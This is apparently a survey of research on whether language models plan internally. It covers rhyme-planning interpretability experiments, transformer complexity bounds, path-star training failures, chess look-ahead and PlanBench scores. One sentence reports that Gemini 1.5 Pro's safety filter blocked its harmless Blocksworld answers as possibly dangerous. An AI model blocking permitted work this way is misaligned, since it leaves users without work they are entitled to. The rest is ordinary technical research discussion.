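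Patching the last word in all layers at once produced the new rhyme in 76% of samples from Qwen3 32B, 75% from Llama 3.1 70B and 85% from Gemma-3 27B. Patching the newline did so in 67% of samples from Gemma-3 27B, but in no more than 7% from any other model. The paper says that only Gemma-3 27B has a newline interval that excludes zero, but its figures show that three Qwen3 sizes do too, each with a rate of 7% and an interval from 3% to 14%. The Qwen3 rates don't grow with model size, though, and the rate for Qwen3 32B was only 1%, so these three results probably matter little.

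By patching one layer at a time, Ma and Rui could also see at which layer the newline became important. In Gemma-3 27B, which has 62 layers, patching the last word worked well in early layers but was much less effective from about layer 30. Patching the newline became more effective at the same point and peaked at layer 33, where 63% of samples used the new rhyme. They call this a handoff. By about layer 30, attention has copied the rhyme information from "fright" to the newline, and the model uses that copy when it writes the second line, so patching "fright" in later layers has much less effect. In Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, patching the last word worked at every layer.

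The paper leaves open whether Gemma-3 27B normally reads the rhyme from the newline or does so only when someone has altered it, but the results suggest that the model normally does. If the second line still took its rhyme mainly from "fright" after layer 30, replacing that word's vector in those later layers would still change the rhyme. It mostly doesn't, so the model must be getting the rhyme from somewhere else, and the newline is the obvious candidate.

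The controls are fairly good. Replacing the last word's vector with zeros, or with a vector from a sentence about the weather, almost never produced the new rhyme. In Gemma-3 27B, patching the comma between the last word and the newline also had almost no effect. Qwen3 and Llama-3 treat the comma and newline as a single token, unlike Gemma-3, but this can't fully explain the difference between the families, because the 4-billion and 12-billion-parameter versions of Gemma-3 never produced the new rhyme after a newline patch.

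Ma and Rui traced the handoff to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30. Three of these place at least 95% of their attention on the rhyme word when the model processes the newline. To isolate the route, the authors used a two-step method called path patching:

1. They ran the "fright" line with only the last word's vector taken from the "fear" line, and recorded what the heads wrote at the newline.
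2. They ran the unmodified "fright" line and inserted the recorded outputs at the newline.

This produced the new rhyme in 57% of samples, about 90% of the 63% rate from replacing the whole newline vector at the best layer. Randomly chosen heads had no effect. All the patching rates come from five pairs of lines, so the 90% is a rough estimate.

The handoff doesn't show whether Gemma-3 27B has chosen a word by the newline. The five heads read from the rhyme word and may copy only its sound. Copying the sound alone would move the cue to a new position, which is enough to meet the paper's definition of a planning site. The experiments also measured only whether the line rhymed, not whether the words before the rhyme led up to it. The evidence for backward planning from the newline comes from Maar and colleagues. In the two Gemma models where newline steering worked, they found that it gave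 nearly the same scores on their planning measures as steering on the last word.

Small models seem to usually read the sound directly from the last word. McLaughlin, Khurana and Merullo (2025), in *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Rhyme*, found an attention head in Llama 3.2 1B that retrieves a word's sound when the model has to list rhymes for it. Their task involved no verse, so it shows how a model finds a rhyme but not when it does so in a poem.

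### Three claims about the newline

In September 2026, Jacopin tested how far the Haiku result extends to models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. He split it into three claims:

- **Position specificity:** an intervention on the rhyme works at only one position.
- **Site identity:** that position is the newline before the line.
- **Plan representation:** features for the planned word are active there before the model writes the line.

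The first claim alone is compatible with improvisation, because an intervention just before the rhyme could change the rhyme even in a model that had not planned ahead.

Jacopin used Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B and the two smallest Qwen3 models, all of which have publicly available cross-layer transcoders. The Haiku team had found its "rabbit" features by tracing back from the finished line. Jacopin had no tool for doing this with the open transcoders on a consumer graphics card, so he compared each feature's output vector with the whole vocabulary, kept the features that pointed to clear English words and grouped them by rhyme.

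Like the search by Nainani and colleagues, this selection favours features that promote a word directly, so the steering tests could miss a plan made of features for a sound or a concept.

To test the first claim, Jacopin used prompts that stopped just before the rhyme word. At each position, he suppressed features for the poem's own rhyme and injected one for a different word. The intervention worked at only one position in each of the seven combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme, which was the last token of the prompt in six combinations and the token before it in the seventh. Only two combinations gave the injected word a high enough probability to change the text, 0.48 in Gemma and 0.85 in Llama. In one of the others, the intervention made the injected word 157 times more likely, but its probability was still only about 0.0000045.

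Randomly chosen features also had their largest effect at the last token, though that effect was much smaller. The location of the largest effect therefore shows where an intervention affects the output most directly, not where the model determines the rhyme.

Jacopin found no support for the other two claims. The same interventions at the newline barely changed the injected word's probability. He also checked every active feature at the newlines and at some mid-line tokens, and counted those whose output vectors pointed to the coming rhyme. In Gemma, these made up 0.00% of active features at newlines and 0.28% mid-line. He writes that the newline share never exceeded the mid-line share, but his table shows it slightly higher in three of the seven combinations. The largest of these differences, 0.76% against 0.69%, is too small to suggest a plan.

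Jacopin's steering tests also had no equivalent of the Haiku study's most persuasive experiment, which removed a plan the model had formed itself. In every combination, the features Jacopin suppressed were already inactive at the last token, where the intervention usually worked. Subtracting an inactive feature removes nothing and only pushes the activation in the opposite direction.

### Letting the model write the whole line

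When a prompt ends just before the rhyme, the model has no line left to plan, so Jacopin also steered at the newline and had the models write the whole last line. Llama 3.2 1B behaved much like Gemma 2 2B with "around". Its line opened with the injected word in 470 of 540 samples, but the steering hardly affected the rhyme.

In Gemma, the number of lines ending in a word from the injected word's rhyme family rose after steering, from 21 to 38 out of 720. Some of these lines ended in the injected word itself. Without them, the count rose from 17 to 23, a difference that chance easily explains.

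Jacopin also tried stricter counts. One excludes every line that contains the injected word, and this count falls from 17 to 0 with steering. He concludes that steering removes rhymes the model would have produced by itself. This doesn't follow, because 703 of the 720 steered lines contain the injected word. At the normal rate, we would expect fewer than one such rhyme in the remaining 17 lines.

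The patching experiment is better evidence because it doesn't depend on choosing features. Jacopin used pairs of poems that were identical up to the last word of the third line, so the patch could carry little except the change of rhyme. The experiment produced 11 redirected lines out of 1,260, compared with 4 without the patch, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.12). The poem's own rhyme appeared in about 30% of lines either way. A patch could hardly have redirected more lines than the model normally rhymes, which is a few hundred, but 11 is still a very small effect.

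The newline did contain some information about the word before it, but the model didn't use that information for the rhyme. The patched lines began with the last word of the other poem's third line 33 times, compared with 4 times without the patch.

The experiment did not include a patch at the last word of the third line, which would have shown whether this set-up can change the rhyme at all. Results from a similar model, Gemma-3 4B, provide part of the missing evidence. Ma and Rui got the new rhyme in 78% of samples when they patched the last word and in none when they patched the newline.

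Jacopin deliberately calls the second and third claims "not recovered" rather than "refuted". An earlier version of the paper concluded that these models improvise, and its reviewers correctly objected that failing to find a plan doesn't prove there is none. The feature tests could have missed a plan, and the patching covered only one model and the newline. The study also can't support conclusions about Haiku itself, which he assumes is a hundred to a thousand times larger, although Anthropic has not published its size.

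### Where the rhyme studies disagree

The table lists the rhyme studies in order of publication. Because each test has problems, some of the verdicts are more cautious than the papers' conclusions.

| Study | Models | Parameters | Intervention | Position | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues, 2025 | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Not published | Suppressing and injecting features | Newline | Forward and backward planning in one couplet; injected endings worked in 70% of cases across 25 poems |
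| Nainani and colleagues, 2025 | Gemma 2 2B | 2 billion | Subtracting features | Positions with candidate features | Improvisation in one couplet |
| Maar and colleagues, 2026 | 23 versions of Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen3 | 1–32 billion | Steering with average differences | Last word in all; newline in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B | The rhyme sound affects the ending and some earlier words |
| Hanna and Ameisen, 2026 | Qwen3 | 0.6–14 billion | Steering rhyme features | End of first line | Forward planning in the larger models, hardly any backward planning |
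| Ma and Rui, 2026 | Qwen3, Gemma-3, Llama-3 | 0.6–70 billion | Activation patching | Last word in most; newline only in Gemma-3 27B | One model relies on the newline; backward planning not tested |
| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Not published | Editing a description of the activation | Newline | The ending changed about half the time; weak evidence of backward planning |
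| Gurnee and colleagues, 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Not published | Swapping word vectors | All positions | Planning at least one word ahead in one couplet |
| Jacopin, 2026 | Gemma 2, Llama 3.2, Qwen3 | 0.6–2.6 billion | Steering features; patching in Gemma 2 2B only | Newline | No plan recovered at the newline |

Much of the apparent conflict arises only because the results come from different positions. A model could plan equally well whether it reads the rhyme directly from the last word of the first line or copies it to the newline first, so a null result at the newline doesn't contradict a positive one at the last word. This reconciles most of Jacopin's findings with those of Maar and colleagues, though their interpretations are very different.

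Model size explains some of the variation in position. Newline interventions work in Gemma 2 9B but not in Gemma 2 2B, and in Gemma 3 27B but not in Gemma 3 12B. But they fail in larger Llama and Qwen3 models, so something about Gemma's architecture or training must matter too, and nobody has identified what. Maar and colleagues suggest that using the newline may help the two Gemma models plan better, but this is untested.

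The largest disagreement between verdicts comes from how planning is defined. Nearly every model that rhymes, including those with a billion parameters, has a plan if a stored rhyme sound counts as one. A stricter definition requires the model to have chosen a word and shaped the line to suit it, and the good evidence for that is limited to a few couplets, mostly from Claude models. Jacopin blurs this distinction by citing Hanna and Ameisen as having reproduced rhyme planning in Qwen3, since they found forward planning without clear backward planning. Hanna and Ameisen disagree with Maar and colleagues about backward planning mainly because the two groups' tests gave the model different amounts of context.

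Differences in size, position or definition don't resolve whether an open model ever settles on a particular rhyme word before starting the line. Gemma-3 27B is the best model to test. Jacopin's patching controls included pairs of poems whose third lines rhymed with each other, to check that the rhyme stayed the same. Running such pairs on Gemma-3 27B and counting particular words would show whether the newline holds a chosen word or only a sound. If it holds only a sound, the patch should not affect which word the model picks. If it holds a chosen word, that word should appear more often at the end of the other poem.

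## What architecture and training allow

The rhyme studies measured what particular models do. Other researchers ask what kinds of planning a transformer could do at all, given how it works. A language model spends the same time on each token however hard the question is, so Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) argue in a well-known paper, *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, that it "cannot possibly be doing principled reasoning on its own".

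Their example is a yes/no question about whether a theorem follows from a set of axioms in first-order logic. This problem is semi-decidable, which means a program can confirm every theorem that does follow but may run forever on one that doesn't. A language model answers such a question as quickly as a trivial one, so it can't be working out the right answer in every case.

The time per token grows with the length of the text, because attention reads every earlier position. But the number of layers is fixed, which limits how many steps a model can carry out one after another. Complexity theorists have made this version of the argument precise.

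### Fixed depth, with and without written steps

Earlier proofs, which *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) builds on, show that a transformer that answers immediately after reading its input can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve with a polynomial number of gates, including gates that count their inputs. Under standard conjectures, TC⁰ excludes deciding whether a directed path leads from one node of a graph to another. This is about the simplest planning problem, with nodes as states, edges as actions, and the whole graph given in the input.

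Writing intermediate tokens helps because each one brings another forward pass. Let $\mathsf{CoT}(t(n))$ be the problems that some transformer can solve by writing $t(n)$ tokens before its answer, for an input of length $n$. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that

$$\mathsf{TIME}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{CoT}(t(n)) \subseteq \widetilde{\mathsf{TIME}}(t(n)^2 + n^2),$$

where $\mathsf{TIME}$ is what a Turing machine, the standard abstract computer, can solve in that many steps, and the tilde means ignoring logarithmic factors. The left side holds because a transformer can simulate one step of the machine per written token, although the construction needs slightly non-standard attention and normalisation.

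Merrill and Sabharwal left open whether a logarithmic number of written steps adds any computational power. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that a transformer with that many steps stays within TC⁰. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a survey, repeats that result and adds that a transformer with unlimited steps can simulate any Turing machine.

| Written steps for an input of length $n$ | What a fixed-depth transformer can solve |
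|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About $\log n$ | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| About $n$ | All regular languages, which includes tracking the state of a simple machine |
| About $n^2$ | Whether a directed path exists |
| Any polynomial in $n$ | Exactly P, the problems solvable in polynomial time |
| Unlimited | Anything a Turing machine can compute |

*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* shows that a transformer can also solve the directed-path problem without writing intermediate steps if its depth grows with the logarithm of the input length. If depth stays fixed, width would probably have to grow faster than any polynomial in the input length.

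Kambhampati and colleagues anticipate the objection about written steps, and say that chain of thought essentially changes the original prompt or training. This leaves the literal claim about a single token intact, but makes it much less relevant to reasoning models, which routinely write long chains of thought.

### How hard planning is

Bylander (1994) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* that deciding whether a classical planning problem has a solution is PSPACE-complete. This means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026) note in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS¹₁* that the result holds even when each action has at most two preconditions and two effects.

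Planning is hard because a short description can define a huge number of states. Twenty facts that can each be true or false give over a million possible states. Planning is as hard as any problem in PSPACE because a computer with limited memory can be represented as a planning problem in which facts record the contents of each memory cell, actions carry out the computer's instructions, and the goal is for the computer to accept its input. Plans can also be extremely long. The Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 discs takes 1,048,575 moves.

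Unless P equals PSPACE, a transformer with a polynomially long chain of thought can't solve every planning problem, and neither can any other program that runs in polynomial time. Classical planners face the same worst case but still solve many large problems, because their heuristics suit the problems people give them.

Planning in a particular domain can be far easier than planning in general. To find some plan in Blocksworld, one can put every block on the table and then build the goal towers from the bottom up, which takes at most two moves per block. Choosing the next move needs only a few lookups, such as whether the block above has already been moved, so fixed depth shouldn't prevent a model from using this method. Finding a shortest plan, however, is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Blocks can obstruct one another in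 cycles, and it is hard to find the smallest set of blocks to put aside to break those cycles. This complexity could explain why a model misses the shortest plan in a large problem, but it would hardly explain a failure to find any plan.

The TC⁰ limit also covers inputs of any length, but a real model has a maximum input length. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu et al., 2025) proves that a simplified transformer with $L$ layers can decide whether nodes are connected in graphs with a diameter of up to $3^L$. The diameter is the greatest distance between two connected nodes, so six layers are enough for graphs where connected nodes are at most 729 steps apart. By that measure, depth would barely limit a model with dozens of layers on any graph that fits in its prompt.

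Maar and colleagues consider the constant-time argument as an objection to internal planning, but reply that models could still plan in simpler, heuristic ways, as people do when they speak. This seems right. The argument rules out a general planner that works in one pass, but choosing a rhyme in advance doesn't require one. However, a proof that suitable weights exist doesn't show that training will find them, and finding them turns out to be most of the practical difficulty.

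### How next-token training rewards preparation

The experiments by Wu and colleagues on pre-caching show where the training signal for preparation comes from. Let $\ell_j$ be the prediction error at position $j$, and let $\theta_i$ be the copy of the weights that the model uses at position $i$. Training follows the gradient

$$\nabla_\theta \ell = \sum_i \sum_{j \ge i} \nabla_{\theta_i} \ell_j .$$

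The gradient terms with $j > i$ capture how computation at position $i$ affects the loss at a later position $j$. They reward pre-caching, which means computing information at $i$ because it will help at $j$. Wu and colleagues' myopic training removes these terms, so any useful information that a myopic model leaves for later positions is a by-product of predicting the next token.

On their artificial task, the model reads random numbers $x_n$ and usually just has to repeat the current one. With probability $p$, it must instead output

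$$\sum_{i=1}^{10} \sin(10\,x_{n-i}),$$

which is hard to compute all at once but easy if the model has already computed each sine. At $p = 0.01$, a given sine is never needed about 90% of the time. The normally trained model computed the sines anyway. Its error, scaled by $p$, was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic model and 1.26 for a model that always outputs zero.

In ordinary text, the myopic version of GPT-2 had a loss of 3.40, against 3.28 for normal training. A model that could see only the current token had a loss of 5.33, so the myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of context. This is good evidence that most useful context in a small model is a by-product of next-token prediction. It is weaker evidence about planning, because the text came in pieces of only 64 tokens and an average over all tokens would hide a skill that matters for only a few.

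Pre-caching is also a weaker ability than planning. A model can store a sine value that it may use in a later answer, but nothing it writes in between has to lead up to that answer.

### The path-star graph

A model can fail to learn to plan ahead even when training rewards it. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, show this with a path-star graph, in which several arms of equal length lead out from one start node. The model reads the edges in random order, then the start node and a goal node at the end of one arm, and has to write the path between them.

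Only the first step, choosing an arm, is difficult. With five arms, a random choice is right 20% of the time, and the model then only has to follow the edges. Working backwards is also easy, since each node on an arm has just one node before it.

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained two transformers and a Mamba model, which has a different architecture, on 200,000 graphs of the same shape as the test graphs. All three models fitted the training data perfectly, but on new graphs with $d$ arms their accuracy was about $1/d$, the same as guessing.

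The cause is teacher forcing, the standard method of training a model to predict each token from the correct earlier tokens. Suppose the right path is 4, 17, 62, 9. In training, the model is given 17 when it has to predict 62, so it only needs to find the edge that starts at 17. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from its trainer. When they gave trained models a random first node, most followed that arm to its end nearly every time, whether or not it led to the goal.

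Once a model has learned the shortcut, only predicting the first node can still train it to look ahead. To predict that node correctly, the model must trace the whole arm back from the goal, and a partly correct method usually doesn't improve the prediction. If each of five steps could use any of ten operations, there would be 100,000 combinations, and training would give almost no indication of which ones were close to correct.

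This differs from the more familiar criticism that language models' small errors accumulate. With a 1% chance of error per token, a 200-token answer contains a mistake about 87% of the time. A model with that problem may have a good plan and fail to carry it out, whereas the path-star model never learned how to choose the first step. Bachmann and Nagarajan conclude that no added checker could extract a plan from it. That is too strong for this task, because the model would need only about five guesses on average if a checker rejected wrong paths. With ten such choices in a row, it would need nearly ten million.

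### Training changes that repair it

Reversing the answer, so that the model starts at the goal, makes the task easy even for small models trained from scratch. Bachmann and Nagarajan also tried hiding the correct earlier nodes during training. This removed the shortcut and worked on some of the easier graphs, but on most graphs the model couldn't fit even the training data.

A less drastic change is to train the model to predict several future tokens at each position. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, used graphs with two arms, where guessing gives 50% accuracy. With ordinary training, accuracy stayed at 50% however much data they used. Training the model to predict one extra token raised accuracy to 100% with half a million examples, although the trained model still wrote its answers one token at a time. A related method trains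 a model to predict its own next internal state. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that this method reached close to 100% accuracy on every path-star graph tested.

Huang and colleagues explain their result with a two-layer model. The extra prediction gives the first layer a separate training signal for attending to the goal, and the second layer then finds the node that leads there. They saw similar attention patterns in an ordinary eight-layer transformer. The benefit varied a lot between tasks. Predicting seven tokens raised accuracy from 10.4% to 87.5% on 3-SAT, a logic puzzle about satisfying many constraints at once, but only from 60.3% to 64.9% on Countdown, where the model combines numbers to reach a target. Developers already use multi-token prediction to train some large models, including DeepSeek-V3.

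Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, disputes that the path-star failure reveals a basic flaw in next-token training. Ordinary teacher forcing can succeed on small graphs after any of several minor changes:

- hiding or replacing some of the earlier tokens
- sometimes choosing a goal partway along the arm
- mixing arms of different lengths
- training on certain trees instead of simple arms.

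Frydenlund argues that all of these changes let the model learn part of the problem before the whole. Several of them leave the shortcut available, so the shortcut alone can't be the cause of the failure. None of them works well on larger graphs.

Frydenlund also doubts that the task tests planning. In one variant, the model first had to list the end node that belonged to each first node. It could identify the nodes but seldom learned to match them, even though matching them doesn't require choosing between arms. The hard part therefore seems to be tracing an arm rather than comparing possible outcomes.

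Ordinary text resembles Frydenlund's repaired versions more than the original path-star task. Writers often have to plan only one word ahead, as when choosing "an" before "accountant", and sometimes further. A model could learn the short cases first and build up to the longer ones, so the path-star result is weak evidence against rhyme planning.

### Looking ahead in chess

Some networks learn to look ahead in a single forward pass. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program that normally combines a transformer with an external search. The study used only the transformer, which has 15 layers and treats each of the board's 64 squares like a token.

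"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" tested Leela Chess Zero on 22,500 puzzles that the network solved but a weaker version didn't. The experiment replaced activations on one square at a time with those from a slightly altered position. In layer 10, replacing them on the square where the third move would land (the player's own next move after the opponent's reply) reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The most influential unrelated square reduced the log odds by an average of 0.55.

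One attention head often carries information from the third move's landing square back to the first move's. Zeroing the attention weight between those two squares, one of about 1.5 million, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. A probe could also read the third move from the activations with 92% accuracy.

These results show that Leela uses a future move to choose its current one. But they come from puzzles selected because they require look-ahead, and the effects were weaker when the first two moves landed on different squares. The experiments also follow only the best line of play, so they don't show that the network compares several lines.

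A working look-ahead mechanism doesn't always determine the network's move, because learned preferences can override it. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) found this by repeating the tests on puzzles whose solutions the network "forgets" before its final output.

Leela is an imperfect guide to language models. In its network, each square can attend to every other square, and AlphaZero-style training teaches a network to imitate moves chosen by an external search. Training on ordinary text rarely teaches a model to look ahead so directly.

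### How far ahead training can reach

Small transformers can also learn graph search with suitable training examples. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024) trained a six-layer model to name the next node on a path to a goal. When they trained it on simple random graphs, which seldom require looking more than a step or two ahead, it did poorly on longer searches. It was nearly perfect on graphs of up to 41 nodes when they used a balanced mix of search lengths, designed to prevent the model from relying on shortcuts.

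At each node, the trained model stores which other nodes it can reach, and each layer combines these sets. If one layer has recorded that 1 leads to 3 and 3 leads to 5, the next can record that 1 leads to 5. The distance covered can roughly double with each layer, so a model that has learned the method can search long paths with few layers. But the method was harder to learn on larger graphs, and adding parameters didn't help. Letting the model write out its search made the task easier to learn, but the model still had trouble as graphs grew.

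Ye and colleagues found that the training graphs can also be too hard. Models learned the general method from graphs within their capacity, but from graphs beyond it they learned a crude rule based on how many edges each node has.

Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, trained each model on star graphs with arms of a single length, so it had no easier examples to learn from. They asked only for the first node, so the model couldn't use the Clever Hans cheat, which relies on later nodes. An eight-layer transformer learned to look three steps ahead but failed at four, and adding layers didn't help. This supports the view that learning fails for lack of partial credit, even when no shortcut is available.

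Scale raised the limit only slightly. Fine-tuned versions of Qwen3 32B and GPT-4o reached five steps, and GPT-5.4, a 2026 model, reached seven from examples in its prompt with written reasoning switched off. Models could carry out a longer search than they could discover in training. Those trained on five-step problems could solve some with up to eight steps, although models learned nothing when trained directly on problems with six, seven or eight.

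*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) argues that models trained on example plans tend to memorise which places connect. A model shown a route from A to B and another from B to C, for example, may not infer that A leads to C. According to the paper, reinforcement learning improves generalisation by letting the model explore routes that the examples left out. However, a model could learn more routes this way without looking further ahead in a single pass.

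Writing out the steps removed the limit that Xu and colleagues found. When they trained models to write out the path back from the goal, the models learned to solve 20-step problems, the longest tested, within 20 training updates. The researchers then gradually removed the written steps from the small transformer's training. Afterward, the model could look six steps ahead internally on graphs with two arms, twice as far as when it had been trained on final answers alone.

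## PlanBench and the scores of successive models

Most of the public argument about whether language models can plan has been about PlanBench, which Valmeekam and colleagues first released in 2022. They modelled its problems on those of the International Planning Competition, where researchers compare classical planning programs.

### From a PDDL file to a marked answer

PlanBench started with two domains. In Blocksworld, a hand moves blocks one at a time. The main Blocksworld test set has 600 problems with three to five blocks. In Logistics, which has 285 problems, trucks carry packages within cities and aeroplanes carry them between cities.

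A program generates each problem in PDDL, and the classical planner Fast Downward solves it to provide a reference plan. Templates then turn the PDDL into English, so that `(on b c)` becomes "the blue block is on top of the orange block". The prompt describes the actions and their restrictions, gives a solved example and ends with a new problem.

Software converts the model's answer back into PDDL, and a program called VAL applies the actions one by one to check that the plan is valid. A plan can pass without matching the reference plan, but an answer counts as wrong if the software can't extract a plan from it.

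Writing a plan is only one of eight tasks. These are GPT-4's scores on Blocksworld from 2023:

| Task | What the model has to do | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Plan generation | Write a valid plan | 34% |
| Cost-optimal planning | Write a valid plan with the lowest cost | 33% |
| Plan verification | Decide whether a plan works and, if not, identify a flaw | 59% |
| Plan execution | Give the state that results from a series of actions | 32% |
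| Replanning | Write a new plan after an unexpected change | 48% |
| Plan generalisation | Apply the pattern of an example plan to a new problem | 28% |
| Plan reuse | Solve a problem that needs only the first part of the example plan | 65% |
| Goal reformulation | Solve the example problem again with its goal stated differently | 58–87% |

GPT-4 did best on the tasks where it could copy all or part of the example plan. Its low score on plan execution is more revealing, because a model that can't predict the results of a series of actions can hardly choose actions based on them. But that task is strict, since the model has to give the whole resulting state.

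At least one of the published prompts contains a mistake. In a Logistics example for cost-optimal planning, a flight takes five minutes and loading or unloading takes one. The example plan has two flights, one loading and one unloading, so it takes 12 minutes, but the prompt gives the total as 4. This could mislead a model about how long plans take, but it doesn't affect plan generation, the task scored in the rest of this section.

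### A four-block problem

In one of PlanBench's sample problems, a red block is on a blue one and a yellow block is on an orange one. The blue and orange blocks are on the table, and the goal is to have orange on red. With initials for the colours, the start state and goal are

$$I = \{\mathrm{on}(R,B),\ \mathrm{on}(Y,O),\ \mathrm{table}(B),\ \mathrm{table}(O),\ \mathrm{clear}(R),\ \mathrm{clear}(Y),\ \mathrm{handempty}\}, \qquad G = \{\mathrm{on}(O,R)\}.$$

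A block is clear if nothing is on top of it and the hand isn't holding it. There are four actions:

| Action | Preconditions | Makes true | Makes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| pick-up(x) | clear(x), table(x), handempty | holding(x) | clear(x), table(x), handempty |
| put-down(x) | holding(x) | clear(x), table(x), handempty | holding(x) |
| stack(x, y) | holding(x), clear(y) | on(x, y), clear(x), handempty | holding(x), clear(y) |
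| unstack(x, y) | on(x, y), clear(x), handempty | holding(x), clear(y) | on(x, y), clear(x), handempty |

The shortest valid plan has four steps:

| Step | Preconditions that VAL checks | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| unstack(Y, O) | on(Y, O), clear(Y), handempty | R on B; B and O on the table; R and O clear; hand holding Y |
| put-down(Y) | holding(Y) | R on B; B, O and Y on the table; R, O and Y clear; hand empty |
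| pick-up(O) | clear(O), table(O), handempty | R on B; B and Y on the table; R and Y clear; hand holding O |
| stack(O, R) | holding(O), clear(R) | O on R, R on B; B and Y on the table; O and Y clear; hand empty |

The final state contains on(O, R), so VAL accepts the plan.

A plausible mistake is to put the yellow block on the red one instead of on the table:

1. unstack(Y, O)
2. stack(Y, R)
3. pick-up(O)
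4. stack(O, R)

The first three actions are legal. The fourth fails because yellow is on red, so clear(R) is false. The error is in the second step, but a planner can recognise it there only by remembering that orange must go on red two steps later.

GPT-4 solved this problem in six steps. After putting yellow on the table, it unnecessarily put red on the table too, then stacked orange on red. The plan is valid, so it passed the plan generation task, but it would fail the cost-optimal planning task because four steps are enough.

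### The same problem under other names

Blocksworld appears in many textbooks and papers, so a model may have seen plenty of solved problems in training. PlanBench therefore includes versions that keep the structure of the problems but rename the actions and conditions. In Mystery Blocksworld, picking up a block is called "attack", putting it down is "succumb", stacking is "overcome" and unstacking is "feast". The condition that a block is clear is called "province", being on the table is "planet", being held is "pain", and an empty hand is "harmony". A block that sits on another "craves" it.

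The four-block problem also appears in this version, where the solution is to feast object d from object c, succumb object d, attack object c and overcome object c from object a. A randomised version uses strings such as "j4gv801gnu2it0yj" instead of misleading words. Neither change affects a classical planner.

Renaming doesn't change which moves are legal or which plans are valid. If a model scores lower on the same problems after renaming, and the prompt is otherwise the same, the names must have caused the drop. The model may have memorised the original solutions, but there are other possible explanations. Familiar names may help it keep track of the state, misleading ones may interfere, and long random strings are easy to copy wrongly.

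In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) gave Qwen 2.5-72B, a 2024 model, the same 40 Blocksworld problems with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the action and predicate names replaced by meaningless tokens. The model solved 27 problems (67.5%) with the ordinary names and 16 (40%) with all of them replaced.

The model attempted every problem, and the additional failures came from malformed and illegal actions. Debnath and colleagues attribute the whole drop to how easily the model can interpret the names. That explanation is reasonable, but the model can also produce a malformed action by writing down a good plan incorrectly, so its planning may have suffered less than the drop suggests.

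### Scores before reasoning models

In 2023, GPT-4 solved 206 (34%) of the 600 ordinary Blocksworld problems, up from 41 (7%) for InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model. Given one example solution in the prompt, GPT-4 solved only 26 of the Mystery problems and 12 of the randomised ones.

Valmeekam and colleagues also marked GPT-4's plans under looser rules. In the loosest version, every action was legal and nothing that became true became false again. Many plans still didn't reach the goal, so GPT-4 wasn't failing just because it overlooked preconditions. It also didn't reliably do better on problems with shorter solutions, though one would expect that of a system that searches for a plan.

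*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) reported that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had the best score by September 2024 among models not trained to reason at length, at 62.6%. Claude 3 Opus reached 59.3% and GPT-4o 35.5%. On Mystery Blocksworld, none of the models reached 5%, and most solved nothing without an example. Gemini 1.5 Pro has no Mystery score because its safety filter blocked the answers as possibly dangerous content.

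The researchers then gave GPT-4 a key that translated the Mystery terms back into blocks and a table. It scored 10%, but it should have come close to its ordinary score of 34% if unfamiliar names had been the only obstacle. GPT-4 also had to translate its plan back into the Mystery terms, which gave it another chance to make mistakes, but the result suggests that it was bad at combining translation and planning even with the key.

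Scores from this period also depended heavily on the prompt and on whether the model revised its plans. In the same comparison, Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 23.8% of the ordinary problems without an example. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) got 49.8% on PlanBench's problems with three to five blocks from an October 2024 version of the model, using PDDL prompts and worked examples. When they had the model criticise and revise its own plans over several rounds, without an outside checker, the score rose to 89.3%. The same method raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 68% to 89.5%.

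### OpenAI's o1 in September 2024

OpenAI's o1-preview was the first reasoning model that the PlanBench group tested. The group published its first results about a week after the model's release, and *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) added the Logistics domain the following month.

| Problem set | Number of problems | Solved by o1-preview | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
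| Blocksworld | 600 | 97.8% | 40 seconds |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 600 | 52.8% | 83 seconds |
| Randomised Blocksworld | 600 | 37.3% | 111 seconds |
| Logistics | 200 | 94% | 84 seconds |
| Randomised Logistics | 200 | 52% | 167 seconds |

These scores are for prompts without a solved example. The smaller o1-mini solved 56.6% of the ordinary Blocksworld problems, 19.1% of the Mystery ones and 3.5% of the randomised ones.

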